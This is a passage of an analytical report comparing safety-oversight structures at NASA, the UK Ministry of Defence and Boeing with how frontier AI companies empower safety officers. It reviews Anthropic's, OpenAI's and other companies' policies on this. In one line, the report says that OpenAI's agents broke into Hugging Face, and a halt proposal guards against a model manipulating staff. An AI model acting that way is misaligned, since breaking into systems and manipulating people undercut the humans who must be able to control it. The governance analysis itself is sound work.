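The present system faced its hardest public test in 2024 with Boeing's Starliner capsule. NASA had paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop spacecraft that the companies would own, and bought rides for its astronauts. Under this arrangement, NASA's engineers saw less of the hardware than they had with the shuttle. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing at first. NASA had some contractual rights to see Boeing's flight simulator data but did not use them, so it never fully analysed the simulation failures.

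Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight had suggested that they could get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk and launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024. The technical authorities must agree to a launch with a known risk of this kind, so they presumably did. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the program had been within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. An engineer who wanted a long series of thruster tests would usually have had to ask for a delay.

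Five of the Starliner capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and for a time it could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of them and it docked. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks over whether the two astronauts should come home in it. By August, Boeing's managers were convinced that the capsule was safe, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). NASA decided to fly it back empty and leave the astronauts on the station until a SpaceX capsule could collect them. During the return, a thruster in the crew module also failed. If its one remaining backup had failed too, anyone aboard would have died.

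NASA could overrule Boeing and did, which probably counts as a success for keeping the decision away from the company that wanted its spacecraft vindicated. But the debate inside NASA went badly. Some of the 66 people investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, the same inverted burden of proof that Columbia's engineers had faced. One said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Interviewees also remembered yelling, although Steve Stich, who managed the program, had said in 2024 that he "wouldn't say it was a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

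NASA has a formal dissent process, but staff can use it only once there is a decision to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, the agency's safety chief, recalled one meeting where the only question was whether people had enough data, and most thought more work was needed, according to The Space Review. Because agendas weren't published, staff attended every meeting in case the decision was made there. NASA also didn't classify the flight as a mishap while the astronauts were in orbit. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety advisory panel, thought that doing so soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. The classification took 21 months.

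When NASA released the investigators' report in February 2026, Administrator Jared Isaacman conceded that the aim of having two crew providers had influenced engineering decisions. The investigators made 61 recommendations. NASA does not expect to put astronauts on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

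Refusing Boeing was also unusually easy for NASA because SpaceX's capsule was already flying. The refusal was expensive and embarrassing, but it did not strand anyone for good. In 2003, Columbia's managers had no comparable spacecraft flying on a regular schedule. A safety officer at an AI company will similarly find it easier to hold back a model if the previous one still sells.

### The Nimrod Review

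On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, blamed the Ministry of Defence's "leadership, culture and priorities", FlightGlobal reported. The ministry and its contractors had prepared a safety case, a document meant to show that the aircraft was safe to fly. The review found it full of errors, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a type that had flown for 30 years must be safe. NASA's managers had reasoned about foam in the same way. The officer who led the Nimrod project team was responsible for the aircraft's budget and availability as well as its airworthiness.

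Haddon-Cave wanted one regulator for all military airworthiness, reporting directly to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior civil servant in the ministry. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, the ministry agreed in principle and set up the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010. DefenceTalk (2010) reported that its first head was an air marshal, a three-star officer. Under the new arrangements, named officers called duty holders also took personal responsibility for the safety of flying.

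The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review*, which Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed in a statement that December. According to Toy (2014), then the regulator's head of regulation and certification, one of the four it refused would have had the new regulator issue the release to service, the document that permits the armed forces to fly an aircraft type and sets the limits for flying it. The regulator could write the rules and inspect the services, but the services still signed the releases. There is a case for that, since a regulator who signs a release has to defend it later and may be slower to admit a mistake. It also means that Britain adopted less of the Naval Reactors idea than Haddon-Cave had recommended.

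In 2015 the ministry folded the aviation regulator into a wider Defence Safety Authority, which also covers land, sea and nuclear safety. This suggests officials thought the model worth extending. It is much harder to tell whether the model has saved aircraft, because serious military crashes are rare and Britain's fleet shrank over the same period.

### Boeing's delegated certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design. The law lets it delegate some of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. For decades the FAA appointed these people individually, and they dealt directly with its specialists. From 2009 Boeing ran them as an internal unit under FAA supervision and chose the unit's members. They approved designs on the government's behalf, but Boeing reviewed their performance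 as it did for its other employees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings. An international team of aviation authorities, reporting in October 2019, found signs that Boeing's certifiers had worked under undue pressure. The House transportation committee, which published its findings in September 2020, obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its height. Of the certifiers who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some certifiers had raised concerns inside Boeing, including about MCAS, that never reached the FAA.

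The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts, for example over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. So moving the certifiers into the government would not have solved the whole problem, because a public official may also want a large manufacturer to meet its deadlines.

The survey is good evidence that people felt pressure, but weaker evidence that pressure caused the crashes. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and correct it within seconds, and a certifier with a guaranteed job might have shared that assumption.

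In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since the start of 2022, the Act has required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer picks as a certifier. It also gives certifiers FAA advisers to consult and sets civil penalties for interfering with certifiers' work. The FAA must check certain safety assumptions itself, including those about how pilots will react, before it delegates work on a critical design feature.

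Congress left the certifiers on Boeing's payroll. The Act also set up an expert panel to examine the system, and the panel reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had reorganised the unit to separate certifiers further from the managers of aircraft programs. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and the order of furloughs.

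### Funding, reporting line and removal

| Role | Who pays | Who the holder reports to | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE auditors | The Navy | Naval Sea Systems Command | The Navy, under its ordinary rules |
| NASA warrant holders, 2005 | Headquarters | The chief engineer | The chief engineer, by withdrawing the warrant |
| NASA technical authorities today | NASA, outside program budgets | A separate line up to the Administrator | Managers in that line |
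| Head of the UK aviation regulator, 2010 | Ministry of Defence | The Second Permanent Under Secretary | The ministry |
| Boeing certifiers before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing managers | Boeing |
| Boeing certifiers now | Boeing | A company unit, with FAA advisers | Boeing, with penalties for interference |

None of these roles has a protected term like the reactor director's. SUBSAFE's record therefore suggests that an organisation can do without strong protection against removal, at least where the standards are clear. An auditor can point to a missing test record for a pipe joint, and an admiral will struggle to dispute it. An AI safety officer who thinks a model's behaviour is worrying would have no such record, and so would be easier to overrule and replace.

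Investigators criticised the funding or reporting line in three of the cases. At NASA before 2003 and at Boeing, the organisation under scrutiny paid the people scrutinising it, and in the Nimrod team one officer was responsible for both the work and its scrutiny. Separate inquiries in two countries reached this conclusion, but not fully independently, because Haddon-Cave had read the Columbia report and drew explicit parallels with it. Because public inquiries follow accidents, there is also no way to count how often safety staff report to the launch manager without an accident.

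Independent pay is not enough. NASA's technical authorities had it during Boeing's Starliner program, and people still stopped speaking up. The closest available comparison is SpaceX, which worked under the same NASA office, the same kind of fixed-price contract and the same technical authorities. By February 2026, SpaceX had flown 13 crews for NASA. Boeing had flown one, and NASA had to send Boeing's capsule home empty.

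## Who has proposed such authority for AI companies, and what do they ask for?

No published plan seems to ask for a safety officer inside an AI company with the powers and protections of the director of Naval Reactors. People who invoke Admiral Rickover mostly want the government to build things faster. Those who want a senior safety executive at AI companies have mostly borrowed the role from banks and listed companies, where it is only advisory. A few people ask for a binding power to stop work, but they would give it to a board or an outside body. The most detailed of these plans is for a government project that does not exist.

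### Rickover as a model for building AI

Two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, have come closest to proposing a Naval Reactors for AI. In *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, written for War on the Rocks while the Pentagon was still setting up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, they asked the Navy to put one person in charge of getting AI-enabled weapons to the fleet. That person would answer to the Chief of Naval Operations and control the program's structure, training and choice of people. The Joint Center might supply a second source of authority from outside the Navy, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for Rickover.

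McLemore and Jimenez kept features that AI safety proposals usually drop, including the two chains of command and the control over personnel. But they wanted a leader who would push the program forward, and they asked for no fixed term or protection against dismissal. They also warned that switching off an AI system in the middle of a fight may not be the safest choice. (The probable reactor shutdown on Thresher is a naval example of the same problem.)

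In *Rickover's Lessons*, Charles Yang, a former AI adviser at the Department of Energy, draws lessons for industrial policy from the same history. He makes no proposal about AI, but he describes the kind of separation between overseers and contractors that an AI safety office would need. Rickover posted project officers at his contractors' sites and had them report problems straight to him. He told one of them not to have dinner with the contractor's staff, and "not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs". Safety staff at an AI company lack this distance because they eat lunch every day with the people whose model they are judging.

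### The chief risk officer

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has argued that AI companies should adopt the "three lines of defence", a structure many banks use to divide responsibility for risk. Managers who run the business are responsible for the risks it creates. A chief risk officer and their staff advise those managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board.

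*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, contains a detailed proposal. A company's chief risk officer would be accountable for how it manages risk but would not make the risk decisions, so the officer could recommend a delay but not impose one. Campos and colleagues argue that someone who both advises on a decision and makes it has a conflict of interest, and that managers without an independent adviser will give in to deadlines.

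Under the binding rule in their framework, a company first states how much risk it will tolerate, then picks a measurable warning sign and the safeguard that must accompany it. In their hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have a specified level of security, meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company can't reach that level, it must halt development until it can.

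A rule like this could restrain a chief executive better than an officer would, because it applies without anyone having to win an argument first. But someone still has to decide whether the 60% figure is right and whether the safeguard works. Campos and colleagues concede that linking test scores to real harm remains difficult. They would prefer a regulator to set the tolerable level of risk, as the FAA does for aircraft (less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours), but until then the company sets its own. Senior managers would therefore hold most of the powers over thresholds and exceptions that NASA's shuttle managers held, while a risk officer could only object.

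Campos and colleagues also want companies to do most of the risk work before the final training run, partly because they face less commercial pressure at that stage than just before a release. This seems sensible whoever makes the decision.

The idea of a risk officer had expert support early on. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023, in which 51 of 92 invited experts from AI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 statements about what the companies should do. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average score was 1.4 for having a chief risk officer, 1.4 for a board risk committee and 1.3 for an internal audit team. At the time, none of the leading companies appeared to have any of the three.

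These scores are less impressive than they look, since the average across all 50 statements was 1.39 and only 4.5% of ratings expressed any disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that people agreed because the statements were abstract. A respondent could endorse a chief risk officer without deciding whether that officer should be able to stop a launch. They also chose the experts themselves, probably favouring people they knew. They suggested that future surveys include people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

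The statement on pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities scored 1.6, while treating internal deployment like external deployment scored 1.0 and notifying a state body before release scored 0.9. Respondents from AI companies gave notification 0.5 and academics gave it 1.5, though the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. State involvement kept Rickover in his job, but if these views were typical, experts in 2023 favored it less than they favored the officer.

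In July 2025 the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which turns much of the banking design into written commitments. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the makers of the most capable models, it divides responsibility for "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm, four ways:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles the risk.
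- Executives who run the core business, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risk and manage it.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person may not also run research or product development.
- Internal auditors, or someone in a similar role, provide assurance that the arrangements work.

Companies that sign also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which would make them less dependent on the builders for evidence. The companies promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they don't need the monitoring executive to agree. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act against companies, but no outside body protects the executive.

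The EU is stricter with banks. Under its capital rules, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. Lehman Brothers, an American bank not subject to such a rule, moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to another job in 2007 and collapsed the next year. The Code has no equivalent rule, so an AI company could copy the rest of the banking design and still be able to remove its risk officer more easily than a European bank could.

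NVIDIA's safety framework gives separate risk teams the authority to "intervene" in launch decisions, which could mean anything from sending a memo to blocking a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA half marks for defining who owns each risk, because the framework mentions clear responsibilities without naming any owners.

### Proposals for a power to stop

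In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She takes no position on whether it should. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal power to decide whether the project may train a large model at a new scale of computing power or use a trained model for certain kinds of research.

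The technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before pretraining, after it, before internal deployment, and before giving the model more access to systems or data. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The board would therefore have a concurrence right with no appeal inside the project. Without that majority, work would stop, which reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

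She would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, as a worker on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord. One designated person would carry out the halt and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. A saboteur could abuse this power for only about an hour before someone senior had to agree. A company could adopt this part of the plan without waiting for Congress, and a short halt would cost it far less than a postponed launch.

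Hastings-Woodhouse would model the AI board's appointments on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The President appoints the Safety Board's members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to the Safety Board's recommendations but can reject them, so she would give the AI board binding powers more like the Commission's.

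Like the director of Naval Reactors, her board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy to others. But it would check the builders' work instead of directing it, and it might struggle to find members. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. The Navy, by contrast, has trained reactor engineers for decades and picks the directors of Naval Reactors from among them.

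Proposals for private companies call for strong authority but give few details. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post, calls for an independent body that could halt a company's progress at each new level of capability, with authority that is "structural, not advisory". It does not specify who would appoint or pay the members, or who could dismiss them. The post also claims that Apollo never redefined a milestone because of schedule pressure, but NASA sent Apollo 8 to orbit the moon in December 1968 partly because the lunar module it was supposed to test was running late.

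*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues for binding vetoes with automatic penalties, drawing on nuclear non-proliferation, export controls and institutional review boards. Review boards may be the most useful precedent for a company, because most are part of the institution they restrain. A university's board must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Under US federal rules, university officials can block a study the board has approved but cannot approve one it has refused.

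The university appoints the board's members, and they have nothing like an eight-year term. They can refuse a study mainly because the university would risk its federal research funding by ignoring them. So a concurrence right that management can't override already exists at many private institutions. But a university rarely depends on any one study, while an AI company may depend on its next model.

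### What the proposals borrow and leave out

| Proposal | Power | Reports to | Term | Outside backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War on the Rocks: head of a Navy AI program | Runs the program | Chief of Naval Operations | None given | Possibly the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Campos and colleagues: chief risk officer | Recommendation | Informs senior management and the board | None given | External auditors |
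| EU Code: monitoring executive | Recommendation | Left to the company | None given | European Commission, for the company's duties only |
| Hastings-Woodhouse: expert board | Concurrence, and the final say on restarting a halted run | Independent of project staff | None given (five years at both bodies it copies) | Act of Congress |
| Hastings-Woodhouse: technical staff | Stop, which others can lift | Compliance and risk teams, then the board | Not applicable | Whistleblower law, if Congress extends it |
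| *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*: independent body | Stop | None given | None given | None given |

Most of these proposals copy Naval Reactors' technical expertise and some of its independence from people working to a deadline. None of those meant for companies gives the safety officer a long fixed term, requires a second party to agree to a dismissal, or lets the safety office decide who may operate the most dangerous systems. One likely reason is that they were meant to be adopted voluntarily, and a chief executive will accept an adviser much more readily than an equal.

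### The case for leaving the decision elsewhere

Some people would keep release decisions with the chief executive and senior managers, who know the model best and can order repairs. Owning the risk also keeps them from blaming someone else for a bad release. If a safety officer has to sign, a manager may feel free to push for the launch and leave the danger to the officer. This argument is fairly strong for Naval Reactors, which keeps its reactors for decades, but weaker for an AI company, which would bear only a small part of the harm.

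Others look to the board. Campos and colleagues point out that it is the only body inside a company that oversees senior management and is specifically tasked with thinking about the longer term. But a board that meets every few weeks is poorly placed to stop a training run at short notice.

A third group would start by changing company culture. *high reliability orgs and ai companies*, a forum post, urges AI companies to begin now, because a comparable effort at the hospital group Genesis took eight years. The silence of some NASA staff over Starliner supports part of this argument. But eight years is a long time in AI, whereas a company can rewrite an officer's powers in a week.

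The best argument against relying on an officer, made by supporters of a regulator, is that an officer can hold back only one company. If a rival releases a similar model the next month, the public may be no safer. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor got ahead. A regulator can bind every company. Even OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that representative government should decide how society manages these risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set the safety standards and that the government have an emergency power to intervene.

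According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters of licensed private inspectors say that government agencies understand the technology less well than the companies do. But the developers would pay those inspectors, much as Boeing paid its certifiers.

A regulator may also be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan that would require a federal agency to evaluate each frontier model before release. The agency could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without the evaluation. A company could weaken its safety officer's concurrence right in the same way, by counting silence after ten days as consent and keeping the office too small to finish its review in time.

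## What can safety officers inside AI companies decide today?

Judging by their published policies, no leading AI company gives a safety officer the final say over training, internal use or release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, because he or she approves the company's risk assessments jointly with the chief executive. At OpenAI, a group of safety staff makes recommendations and the chief executive decides. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have left such decisions to committees or senior executives, or have not said who makes them.

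### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic promised to appoint this officer in the first version of its safety policy, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The officer's present duties are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and deals only with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by the models themselves. The officer must:

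- propose updates to the policy as needed
- approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources
- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy
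- make judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

The duty to approve decisions matters most. An officer with that duty can presumably also refuse approval, which would amount to a concurrence right over both training and release. But the policy doesn't define "relevant" or mention hazardous evaluations, so it is unclear whether the officer has a say over those.

The policy's main checkpoint is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The company publishes one every three to six months. Its experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the staff's criticism to the board and to the Long-Term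 Benefit Trust, the trustees who elect most of the board. Neither body normally has to approve anything.

The exception is when Anthropic argues that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy doesn't say who judges how large a role the argument played, so the chief executive and the officer could perhaps avoid the extra approval by relying on a different argument.

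A Risk Report also comes after the public is already using the models it covers, and Anthropic doesn't publish one with each release. If the company determines that a model it uses internally is significantly riskier than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, and the next Risk Report assesses whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review before internal deployment, but the policy doesn't require such a review. So for any particular model, the officer's approval matters more than the joint signature on the report.

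Suppose the officer thinks a new model needs another month of testing and the chief executive disagrees. The policy has no procedure for settling the dispute. Its wording somewhat favours the officer, because both of them must approve the report. But an unsigned report doesn't halt a training run or withdraw a model, and the policy contains no instruction for staff to wait if the officer refuses to approve a release. At NASA, such a dispute would go up through two separate lines of managers. At Anthropic, the officer could perhaps file a report of noncompliance, as any employee can. The company promises protection from retaliation to people who file these reports, and promises to notify the board promptly if it substantiates one that involves a material safety risk.

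The officer can make at least one decision alone, which is to require an outside review of a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The chief executive, the board and the Trust can each require the review too, but the chief executive can't prevent it by disagreeing with the officer. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy together, so if both must agree to a proposal, the officer can also block changes.

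The policy doesn't set a term for the officer, list grounds for dismissal or require anyone's consent to a dismissal. Changing the policy requires the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust, but replacing the officer apparently doesn't, so a chief executive who found the officer an obstacle could more easily replace them than change the policy.

### Who holds the post

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't name the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in October 2024, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*.

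McCandlish may since have taken the job back. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. McCandlish responded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote "I lead much of our safety work", defended the company's redactions and promised a report on where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. That sounds like the officer's job, but he didn't use the title.

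Kaplan and McCandlish both help to build the models. According to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*, Kaplan heads scientific research and technical development, while McCandlish is responsible for the technical design of Anthropic's AI systems and for its policies on risk. In this respect the post is more like that of the director of Naval Reactors, who also builds what he checks, than like a separate safety office.

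A co-founder has some protection in practice. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and it would be awkward for the chief executive to dismiss one of them. But that protection is personal, as Rickover's friendships in the Senate were, and a hired successor wouldn't have it.

Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a monitoring executive. If its safety officer is still Kaplan, he can't also hold that role, because he heads research.

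### A judgement call in November 2026

The policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automated research was the probable cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

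Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded on its policy page that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

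Five days after METR's review, Anthropic amended its investor prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated a day before the amendment and said Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the company wasn't certain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

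Anthropic's obligations depend on whether a model has crossed the threshold or is only close to it. Outside review is required for a model that has crossed it, so one could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet. A separate commitment applies once Anthropic "will imminently develop" such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The first condition now looks close to met, but the second probably isn't, given how closely the leading companies compete.

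The officer's job includes settling such questions of interpretation. This is real power, similar to the power over waivers that the Columbia investigators wanted to take from NASA's shuttle managers. It is easy to miss, because an officer who reads a clause narrowly never has to refuse anyone anything. Anthropic doesn't always read its duties narrowly, since it let METR review the research section of its August report before it had determined that the threshold was met.

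### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's safety policy is the Preparedness Framework. Under its April 2025 version, staff test new models for dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, judges whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. It then reviews the proposed safeguards and advises whether they are adequate. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. The framework also covers some agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

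The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The group can't delay or block anything. If it recommends against a release, the chief executive can go ahead anyway, although the advice is recorded and board members can see it on request.

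OpenAI's arrangement is clearer than Anthropic's because everyone at OpenAI can tell who wins a disagreement between the group and the chief executive. At Anthropic, the outcome would probably depend on the two people involved. An officer with a strong reputation might do better under Anthropic's vague rule, but the choice of rule might make little difference to an officer with a weak one.

OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the technical work behind the framework, and the job has changed hands quickly. In July 2024 the company moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later led the work, but in July 2025 he was running the company's recruiting. In December 2025 chief executive Sam Altman advertised the post. There is no public sign that either man lost the job for opposing a release. Neither held it for two years, whereas the director of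 Naval Reactors has an eight-year term, which is meant to outlast any one dispute.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it promised to update the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has two sets of rules: a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework for laws such as California's SB 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the document with legal force leaves out internal deployment decisions, which the Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to approve.

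### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

**Google DeepMind** has a Frontier Safety Framework built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, a model reaching one of these levels leads to a safety case and a review by the company's governance bodies before release. Google extended this process to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework doesn't name an individual officer or explain what happens if one member of a reviewing body objects.

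Under **Meta's** Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, research and product teams assess a model's remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. Meta committed to stop development if it found a critical risk that it couldn't reduce. It did not say who sits on the leadership team or whether any member is independent of the product. In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice.

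**xAI** said in its August 2025 risk management framework that it intended to designate an owner for each main risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The owner would be responsible for reducing that risk, but the framework doesn't give them the power to block a release.

**Microsoft's** Frontier Governance Framework, dated February 2025, is unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name. Under it, the executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance program, or their delegates, decide whether a model with high-risk capabilities can go ahead. Microsoft committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. It has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework doesn't protect that person from dismissal.

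### The officers compared

| Role | Decisions covered | Right | Who can overrule it | Appointment and removal | Who pays | Outside backer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Naval Reactors | All technical decisions about naval reactors | Decides | No fleet commander; Congress can change the law | Two Secretaries, with the President's approval, for eight years; both must agree to end the term early | Federal government | Congress and the President |
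| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports and "relevant" development and deployment decisions | Concurrence, apparently | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic | None for the officer |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Capability levels and safeguards | Recommendation | Chief executive | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | None for the group |
| OpenAI: head of preparedness | Testing and the running of the framework | Recommendation | Chief executive | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | None for the head |
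| Google DeepMind: governance bodies | Release and some internal deployment | Review and approval | Not stated | Not stated | Google | None stated |
| Meta: leadership team | Release and development | Decides | Not stated | Not stated | Meta | None stated |
| xAI: risk owners | The risk assigned to each | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | xAI | None stated |
| Microsoft: AI governance executives | Development and release of high-risk models | Decides | Not stated | Not stated | Microsoft | None stated |

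The rows for Meta and Microsoft look strong because senior executives make the decisions. Those executives have authority, but nothing in the documents makes them independent of the business.

### Nine versions in three years

A company that grants authority in its own policy can take it back in the next version. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

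| Version | In effect from | Some of what changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with a pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More duties for the officer; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; the AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
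| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports and no unilateral pledge to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; confirms that the company may pause anyway |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; full Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance |

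The largest change was in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy now contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone, and a more modest list of the company's own plans. The Responsible Scaling Officer kept the title and duties, but now has much less in the policy to cite when refusing a launch. Previously, if a model was found to have crossed a threshold, Anthropic needed the matching safeguards before it could go on. The same finding now mostly commits the company to security projects, closer monitoring and more disclosure.

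Some of the revisions loosened a requirement shortly before it first applied, or after the company had missed it. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the security standard had to protect against, eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. In 2024 the company found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and the next version doubled the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said that the risks didn't depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model, and that the three-month deadline had led to rushed tests. Both reasons are plausible, and a three-day delay is a trivial breach.

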